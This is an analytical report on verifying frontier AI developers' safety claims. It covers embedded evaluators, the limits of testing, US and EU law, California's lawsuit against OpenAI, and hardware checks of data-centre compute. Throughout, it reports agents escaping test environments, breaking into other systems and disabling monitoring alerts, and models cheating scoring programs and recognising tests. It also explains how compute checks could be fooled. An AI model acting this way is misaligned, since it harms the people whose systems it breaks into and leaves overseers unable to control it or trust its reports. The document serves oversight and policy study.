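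Apollo can confirm the claim only for the parts of training whose records it sees. It also has to trust that those records are complete and that the checkpoints are genuine. Verifying this takes a different kind of technical proof.

Finally, Apollo has to publish its findings. It plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, each setting out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI could ask it to remove the details of the offending exercise as confidential, but Apollo could still state that the claim was false and tell readers that the supporting details were withheld. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Readers won't be able to check the conclusion themselves, but the disclosure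 should prevent them from mistaking a restricted investigation for a complete one.

The claims also depend on each other. Suppose Apollo finds no attempts at subversion in the records of internal use. That is reassuring only if an attempt would have left visible signs, as the claim about detectability says. If that claim is false, the evaluator could not tell whether the models behaved well or hid their intentions.

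### What a test can show

Much of an evaluator's evidence still comes from testing models, and tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model completes a difficult cyberattack in a test, it has the ability to do so, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

Bad behaviour raises a similar problem, and here it is possible to put a number on the uncertainty. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each test, the chance of seeing *n* clean tests in a row is

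(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model misbehaves in 0.3% of tasks, there is about a 5% chance that 1,000 tests will show no misbehavior. A thousand clean tests therefore make a rate much above 0.3% unlikely, but they can't rule out a lower one. At 0.3%, a model that carries out a million tasks a day will misbehave about 3,000 times a day.

Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the settings that produced them. The problem is worse when models recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), on work done with Apollo, warned that this recognition can distort results. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has since written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in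 settings where they believe nobody is watching.

Tests still have some value. Mallen also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. Embedded evaluators have an advantage because they can compare test results with records of a model's ordinary internal work, where it had fewer cues that it was being tested.

How a test is scored can matter as much as the test itself. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how many hours they take a skilled human. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

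For example, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of one length. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 (say, by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program) and fails 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (40 out of 70) if the evaluator discards the 30 attempts in which it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so these tasks are longer than the model's time horizon if cheating counts as failure, but within it under the other two rules.

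There are reasonable arguments for each rule. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may well have been able to do it honestly. For verification, the danger is that somebody chooses the rule after seeing the results. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, then on these figures the scoring rule would determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them. A commitment like that has to state the scoring rule in advance.

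The terms of publication have also changed. METR disclosed at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text. METR would not need such approval for the findings of its embedded team at Anthropic.

### A finding from inside Anthropic

Evaluators with access to a company's records can also answer questions that they could not answer by testing a model. On 5 November, METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, based on internal data from mid-August to late October and interviews with employees. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models and its own estimates of progress.

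METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI explained much of the increase. On benchmarks, Anthropic seemed to have progressed as much in the past year as in the two years before October 2025, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, and outsiders could not have reached it from public documents.

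Even outside evaluators can't fully check how much Anthropic's AI development is accelerating. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration, and METR's own team had some disagreements about the evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risk METR was worried about.

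That is a serious argument, but it also protects Anthropic's commercial interests, as he acknowledged. Readers cannot tell how much of the missing text the safety argument justifies. McCandlish noted that this project began well before the embedded evaluators arrived and is separate from their work. The project is still the best public example of what such access can produce.

### Two standards for judging the contracts

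Within ten days of Amodei's pledge, outside groups had set out what a good arrangement should contain. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September by GovAI, which studies how to govern AI, identifies seven design questions about scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation (whom the evaluators alert when they find something urgent).

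GovAI recommends that the work cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. OpenAI's contracts cover alignment and, provisionally, monitoring. None of the four announced assessments focuses on internal agents' permissions, although the problem in July was that agents got out of their test environment. METR has broad enough access at Anthropic to cover all three areas, and its reports will show whether it does.

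GovAI wants continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Two reports from Apollo's four-month pilot would roughly keep to that pace, but the pilot then ends. Both companies let evaluators in before release, which is the main improvement on older practice.

Escalation may be the most important of the seven. In the Hugging Face case, the break-in began about six and a half weeks after the team noticed agents on the internet, and two weeks after a monitoring tool raised the first alert, so a quarterly report could easily have come too late. Even with a right to publish, evaluators need to be able to reach someone the same day who has the authority to stop a test.

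The other standard is *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. More than 100 people signed the letter, which sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company. Companies should take in several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings. They should have protection against retaliation. They should also have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

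METR's arrangement at Anthropic nearly meets the access condition, though its exception for model architecture goes beyond what the Forum allows. Apollo's arrangement falls well short. The letter calls for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, which are hard to have when the company chooses the staff.

OpenAI's outside evaluators are more varied, with four organisations working on different problems. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). But only METR has the top tier of access.

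Both contracts let evaluators explain what they could not see. The Forum also wants the redaction process to have a time limit and redactions to be made only for purposes such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Anthropic's redaction categories, which are fixed in advance, are closer to this than OpenAI's broader right to ask evaluators to remove confidential evidence.

The signatories include people who work at METR and Transluce, signing in a personal capacity, so evaluators helped to write the standard for their own contracts. Evaluators have an interest in wide access and secure funding. A company could fairly object that its own interest in keeping secrets from rivals had fewer advocates, though this doesn't make the conditions wrong.

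### Money, numbers and fear

The Forum's condition on independence rules out evaluators with other significant business with the company. Accenture appears to fail it, because it also partners with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work. It justified this by the importance and urgency of the work, and said in the same announcement that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources", as CNBC (2026) reported.

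METR is in a better position because it relies on donations and does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. It still depends on the companies for access to unreleased models and free use of their products, and has disclosed that both give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Such relationships are hard to avoid in a field this small. Apollo Research requires anyone with a financial interest in an organisation to withdraw from evaluating it.

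The prospect of acquisition puts a different kind of pressure on Goodfire's independence. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator has a reason to please a developer that might one day buy it.

Companies can influence evaluators through access as well as money. Anthropic and OpenAI choose which evaluators to let in, and one who writes a critical report could lose the next invitation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?"

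Some critics think the teams are too small. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that big banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, though he added that he would still rather have them than not.

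The staffing figures support his view. Six people working for four months provide 24 months of work, or six months for each of OpenAI's four claims. That may be enough to find a serious flaw in the records they examine, but it is not enough to check the conduct of a whole company. METR, which now works inside both companies, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. OpenAI describes its contracts as a first phase and Anthropic is talking to more organisations, so the number of outside evaluators may grow.

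The most troubling dispute is over three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October, while it was still negotiating with evaluators. A spokesperson said they were dismissed for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account. It said that it was committed to embedding external assessors and that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

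The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and the two accounts are less contradictory than they sound. An employee who tells an evaluator something confidential may be both helping a safety investigation and breaking company policy. Outsiders would need to know what the three people shared, whether the policy allowed it, and whether OpenAI had treated similar disclosures to other recipients the same way.

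The dismissals could make embedded evaluation less effective, even if OpenAI was within its rights. Staff who have watched colleagues lose their jobs after talking to evaluators will be careful about what they say, particularly when the company has approved the conversation in advance. The Forum's condition on retaliation would not help them, because it protects only evaluators. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. These interviews would be much safer for employees if each company published a rule on what its staff may tell evaluators before the evaluators arrived.

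## What can governments and courts force into the open?

Embedded evaluators see what their contract with a developer allows, but governments can demand evidence that the developer would rather withhold, and can punish it for refusing or lying.

The mildest legal power is to require a developer to publish information, which leaves most of the wording to the developer. A right to demand documents goes further because it covers material the developer wrote for its own use, such as logs and internal emails. A right to test the model or enter the building lets officials examine it themselves. The American state laws on frontier AI rely mostly on duties to publish and report.

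### What each law allows

| Rule | What developers must report | Who can check | Maximum penalty | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation and, for the most capable models, serious incidents | The European Commission can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework, a public report on each new model, and confidential reports on incidents and internal risks | The Attorney General, through general powers to investigate and sue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
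| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as California | An independent auditor, every year | Fines, with a separate maximum for repeat violations | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
| White House Accord | Nothing by law | An external auditor | None | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

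The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand any information it needs to judge whether the provider of a general-purpose model complies. A provider can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If that information isn't enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and to request access to the source code. Article 93 allows it to require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. None of these articles allows officials to search a company's offices.

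Article 91 does not require the Commission to announce a request. A developer could receive one, answer it and change its conduct without the public hearing about it. That protects trade secrets but makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the power works.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission can argue that a provider's duties cover the training of a model it later sells, but an experimental model that is never sold may be beyond the Commission's authority. This is a serious gap, since experimental models took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

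California's SB 53 covers some of what happens inside the company. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four duties: publish a safety framework, publish a report before offering a new frontier model to others, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The assessments cover risks from the developer's internal use of its own models. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

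The public won't see much of this, because incident reports, assessments of internal risk and reports from employees are exempt from California's public records law, according to the text published by the California Legislature. The state can share incident reports with the governor, legislators, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary.

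Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that breaks into another company and steals code without injuring anyone.

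SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees who take concerns about catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover employees who take those concerns to outside evaluators, so it doesn't resolve the worry about OpenAI's dismissals in October.

New York and Illinois followed the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both states cut the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois shortens it to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

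The bigger change in Illinois is an annual audit. SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent third party to check whether they follow their own frameworks (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York had a clear mechanism for verifying this. The law also sets rules on the auditor's access, record-keeping and publishing results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

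This is the closest any of the American laws comes to verification, but it has two weaknesses. The developer hires the auditor, which raises the same doubts about independence as Anthropic's payments to Accenture. The auditor also measures the developer against the developer's own framework, so vague promises will be easy to meet.

The 2025 versions of two California bills dealt with AI auditors and certifiers. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify developers that volunteered. Neither would have forced a developer to accept an audit.

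The White House Accord, which has the most prominent signatories, also calls for an external auditor. Its signatories include Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sundar Pichai of Google, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But the accord is only a "statement of principles", and a company that signed it would not break the law merely by never appointing an auditor.

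A voluntary promise can gain some legal force indirectly. If a company tells customers that it follows the Accord and it doesn't, a state can argue that the company misled them. California is making a similar argument about OpenAI's statements on safety.

### One false claim

Suppose a developer writes in its published framework that it monitors every test of its AI agents. In fact its monitoring tool covers only 60% of tests, and three engineers have complained about this by email.

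A duty to publish creates a dated public record of the claim. SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The engineers' emails would make that defence difficult. The developer may therefore owe up to $1 million, but nobody outside the company knows that the claim is false.

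Officials could get the emails by demanding documents, if they ask for the right ones. A request for "policies on monitoring" would produce only the written policy, which is flawless. To get the complaints, officials could request "all messages about gaps in monitoring", though lawyers would probably argue for some weeks first about whether that was too broad.

An auditor in Illinois could compare a developer's list of tests with its monitoring logs. If 40% of the tests went unmonitored, a random sample of ten would miss all of them only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). But the check works only if the list is complete, because a developer could pass by leaving its unmonitored tests off the list.

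Testing the model, which is the most intrusive power the EU has, would help little here, because it would show what the model can do today and not whether anyone was watching it last March. If the developer had instead claimed that its model couldn't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, one test in which the model did so could refute the claim, while a search through thousands of emails might find nothing.

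Under the Accord, an external auditor might find the same gap and tell the board, and the company could then keep the finding to itself without penalty.

A lawsuit could reveal the most information. Once a case is under way in California, each side can demand documents from the other, question witnesses under oath and ask to inspect property. But somebody first needs a reason to sue, and in this example nobody outside the company has one.

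### California v. OpenAI

In October 2025 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, ended a long investigation of OpenAI's plan to restructure after winning concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized", according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The attack on Hugging Face gave him a reason to open another formal investigation in September 2026. At the end of that month he served an investigative subpoena, a legal order to provide information, and on 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

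*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, relies on two laws that are not specific to AI. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how safely it develops and tests its models, and that it let agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The other is public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Under these laws, California does not have to show that the attack met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

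California alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, and deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with them. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept these experiments under strict control, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

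The state also alleges that, in other incidents, agents gained unauthorised access to code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases of health information. It alleges that some agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That may be the most worrying allegation for verification, because some of the records a court would want to see come from those monitoring systems.

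California alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. If that is right, a few weeks of legal pressure revealed more than months of blog posts and outside research had. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that on 16 September OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

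Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but it is unclear whether the other 79 were as serious. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) rightly points out that OpenAI reported these cases and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. An agent that made one forbidden web request and an agent that stole passwords could both count as a loss of control. The total number of tests also matters, because 80 failures would be one in 12,500 if there were a million tests, but one in a hundred if there were 8,000.

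California alleges that OpenAI refused to give it details of the incidents. The state says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. Those messages described only some of the incidents, in general terms. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI had not answered "detailed questions" about the incidents.

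If that account is accurate, the response was poor. But only about seven weeks passed between the first subpoena and the lawsuit, and companies often hand over documents in stages while lawyers argue about what the request covers. A judge can also order a reluctant company to comply, so its first response may not be final. The two sides' correspondence would show whether OpenAI was stonewalling or just slow.

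OpenAI rejects the accusation. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California seemed to be singling the company out for a problem all the major AI developers have found. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, including publishing detailed technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's Office and would continue to. He did not dispute the figure of 80 in the statements that NPR and the Associated Press quote.

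OpenAI isn't alone, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their own models. In September, Bonta said his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But similar failures at other companies don't refute the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own.

No court has ruled on any of these allegations, and a press statement isn't a formal reply to a lawsuit. In the latest public development, Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

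The court already has one factual conflict to resolve. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's own technical report, its staff made the connection themselves, though late, and then contacted Hugging Face. The original logs and messages, and the testimony of the people who wrote them, should settle this.

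California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That would have little effect on a company of OpenAI's size. The court could reach a far larger number by counting misleading statements, or the customers who saw them. Even so, the court orders and the evidence are likely to matter more than the penalties.

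### Late and local

Courts are good at establishing facts, because witnesses risk prosecution for lying and each side can challenge the other's evidence. But courts act only when someone brings a case, and that person usually has to point to something that has already gone wrong. California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a trial could be years away, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved several times.

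Judges can order a company to change its conduct. Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order could give an outsider access before the next incident. But the state must first persuade a judge with evidence about what has already happened, and OpenAI holds much of that evidence.

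A lawsuit can also end without the public learning much. Courts often let companies keep trade secrets under seal, and if the parties settle, the court may make no findings. California could win every change it wants from OpenAI in a settlement while the details of the 80 incidents stay sealed.

Geography also limits courts. A judge in San Francisco can compel OpenAI, which is based there, to disclose information, but a Chinese developer with no staff or assets in California could ignore the same order. China's Data Security Law also forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. The EU can fine a foreign company that sells its models in Europe, or bar it from the market, but it has little power over a developer that sells nothing there.

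The state laws may not last in their present form either. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state legislation on AI safety, and Congress could override the states. Reuters reports that some federal legislators have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. Such a law would extend audits to every American developer, but it would not give the US government the right to inspect a data centre in China.

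## How could computing at a known data centre be checked?

The US and China can't subpoena each other's developers, so if they agreed to limit large training runs, each would have to let the other check its compliance. The checks would have to work even if a government tried to cheat. Watching the building wouldn't be enough, because racks of chips look the same whether they are training a permitted model or a forbidden one.

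Researchers have designed ways to check what the chips in a data centre compute. The designs start from hardware because tens of thousands of AI chips are harder to copy or hide than data and code. They assume that the verifier knows where the data centre is, since finding a hidden one is a different problem.

### A training record that is hard to fake

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a scheme that much of the later work builds on. (Chinchilla was a large language model of 2022.) It works roughly like this:

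1. While a model trains, each chip holds a piece of its weights, which changes with every update. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and saves a copy of that piece. If the timing were predictable, the data centre's operator could swap in innocent weights just beforehand.
2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string that acts as a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The verifier can therefore hold the hash without learning the weights.
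3. The operator keeps a record of the whole training run, including the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints of the full model. It gives the verifier hashes of this record too.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes stored on them. For each hash, the operator has to point to a training record that explains it.
5. The two sides re-run parts of that record on computers they both trust. If the record holds up, the verifier checks it against the rules, for example by adding up the compute or searching the data for code used in cyberattacks.

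Inspectors can check the training record against the saved weights, because the data and settings used in training almost entirely determine those weights. An operator who trained a forbidden model would have to invent a lawful training run that produces the same weights to hide this.

Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. For example, a forbidden run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP could occupy about 4% of an operator's 100,000 chips for a year. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips involved would save at least one in any given month. A chip chosen at random would then have about a 3.8% chance of exposing the run, and by Shavit's calculation 60 inspections spread over the year would give a 90% chance of catching it. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would take about 24,300 inspections a year, so the scheme is practical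 only for very large runs.

The main worry is that the operator could fake the training record. Existing methods for checking these records rely on rules of thumb, and researchers have published ways to defeat some of them. A state might also be willing to spend more on the fake than on the original run. Shavit's more promising proposals include making operators submit hashes of the data and settings before training starts, when they can't know which weights the chips will save. This suits a run with fixed data, but it is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where much of the data comes from the model's own attempts at tasks. This limitation matters more now than when Shavit wrote in 2023, because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

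### Re-running a sample

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so the verifier would re-run short segments. It would load one checkpoint, train on the declared data up to the next checkpoint, and compare the result with the recorded one.

Suppose 1% of the segments in a record are false, and the verifier re-runs 300 chosen at random. The chance that it catches at least one is

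1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of segments the verifier must check depends on the share that are false and hardly at all on the length of the record. The verifier needs a larger sample to find rarer false segments. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses the same formula to calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsified 0.1% of its records.

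The compute needed for checking depends on how long the segments are. If a 100-day run is divided into ten-minute segments, there are 14,400 of them, and re-running 300 takes about 2% of the original compute. Re-running 300 one-minute segments would take only 0.2%, but the operator would have to store ten times as many checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes.

These odds also assume that the verifier recognises every false segment it re-runs. If a well-made false segment passes half the time, the chance of catching the operator falls from 95% to about 78%.

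Honestly reported segments can fail too, because two runs of the same training rarely match exactly. Computers round their results, so a total can depend on the order in which numbers are added, and with thousands of chips that order varies slightly between runs. If you round to three significant figures at each step, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when you add the fours one at a time, but 1,010 when you add them to each other first. Small differences like this grow over many updates.

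The usual answer is to accept any re-run whose result is close enough to the original. Each re-run starts from a recorded checkpoint, so errors have little time to build up. But a tight tolerance causes false alarms, and a loose one could let some cheating pass. Baker and colleagues also consider making inference exactly repeatable, which would help stop an operator from hiding information in the leftover variation in a model's answers.

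### Adding up the compute

An operator could keep a truthful record of its lawful work while using the chips' spare capacity for something else, and every segment of the record would still pass the check. To catch this, the verifier has to compare the declared work with everything the chips did, which is called compute accounting.

Imagine a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that runs for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of its top speed:

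100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If an operator with 100,000 chips declares 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of lawful work, based on 40% utilisation, but the true utilisation was 44%, the chips did 10% more work than declared. The extra 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is enough for three secret runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each. To rule out even one such run, the verifier would need to know the utilisation to within about 3% of its true value, because the run would need the equivalent of only 2,900 chips.

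Baker and colleagues accept that checks from outside the chip suit situations where a small undeclared fraction of the computing is tolerable. Those situations will probably become rarer, because the checks' error grows with the size of the data centre, while the compute needed for a dangerous model tends to fall as algorithms improve.

The verifier can narrow the error by timing the segments it re-runs. If a segment is recorded as taking 60 minutes but takes 50 when re-run on similar chips, the operator needs to explain the difference. Two other warning signs, according to Baker and colleagues, are chips that use more power than the declared work needs and physical readings that don't match that work.

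Repeated work makes it harder to account for a data centre's computing. Developers often throw away intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, and they repeat work after a crash. A verifier that counts only the operations a model needs would mistake these repeats for hidden computing. But if the verifier accepted every claim of repeated work, an operator could pass off a secret run as repeats. Re-running the operator's code should help, since deliberate repeats are part of the code and the verifier can time them. The verifier could also estimate how long the job would take an efficient operator, which would expose needless repeats.

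### Power meters

To establish what the chips did, the verifier needs evidence that the operator can't edit. Baker and colleagues describe three technical sources: sensors that measure physical quantities such as power, taps on the network that links the chips, and security features inside the chips. With further development each could support a full check, so a flaw in one need not be fatal. (They add three methods that rely on staff and intelligence agencies.)

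The most visible progress this year has been in power sensing. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The monitoring software had examples only of declared work (idling and the two stages of answering a prompt) and treated anything else as suspicious. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised it in any of five ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

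That is an impressive result for a sensor clamped to a cable, but the test was tiny. The model had 168 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of a large one. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. That estimate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, and a verifier would probably combine readings from many sensors, but the test doesn't show that the method would work at scale.

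An alarm also shows only that the chip did undeclared work, which could be secret training or a physics simulation that somebody forgot to declare.

Determined cheats may evade detection better than Kimpson's disguises did. Kimpson reports that two other studies from 2026, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy. Detection fell against some disguises that were new to their systems, to 43% in the worst case. An extra test brought Gargiulo and Kulp's figure back up to at least 98%. Kimpson did not test the disguise that had reduced detection the most.

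The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal from then on, without any sign that it has stopped working. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording and later run some known training to check that the alarm still goes off. The recording should also cover several days. In a rough check, a monitor that relied on a recording from one session flagged 29% of ordinary work on other days.

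*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computing, of any kind, is consistent with a given power reading. According to Kimpson, the limit becomes much tighter once the verifier can re-run the declared work. This makes sense, because the verifier can then better estimate how much power that work should have used.

### Chips that certify their own work

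Features inside the chips would give the most detailed evidence. Secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved system software. Confidential computing lets only an approved program read the data, and the chip signs a statement of which program it ran. Together, these features could certify that a particular model was produced from particular code and data. Baker and colleagues report that a limited version of this is already available as open-source software.

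These features have a poor security record. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features in 2024. Flaws in the hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s, about as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

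Rival states would find it even harder to trust the chip's supplier. A Chinese verifier might suspect that a chip designed in America hides a way to forge certificates, and an American verifier would suspect the same of a Huawei chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished cutting-edge chip, at least not without destroying it.

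One proposal is for chip designers to disclose their designs and let the other side take apart a random sample of chips. Another is to do the checking with simpler devices outside the AI chip, such as sensors and network equipment. These don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could make them together in older factories or inspect them more thoroughly.

### Taps on the network

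Thousands of chips can train one model only if they constantly exchange data. A tap on the cables between them could log a random sample of this traffic, and the verifier could compare it with the work the operator declared. A tap would reveal the most between individual chips, but the networking equipment there is proprietary and sometimes comes in the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign it. Taps between servers or racks are easier to add but capture less data. The verifier also learns little if the traffic is encrypted and the operator keeps the key.

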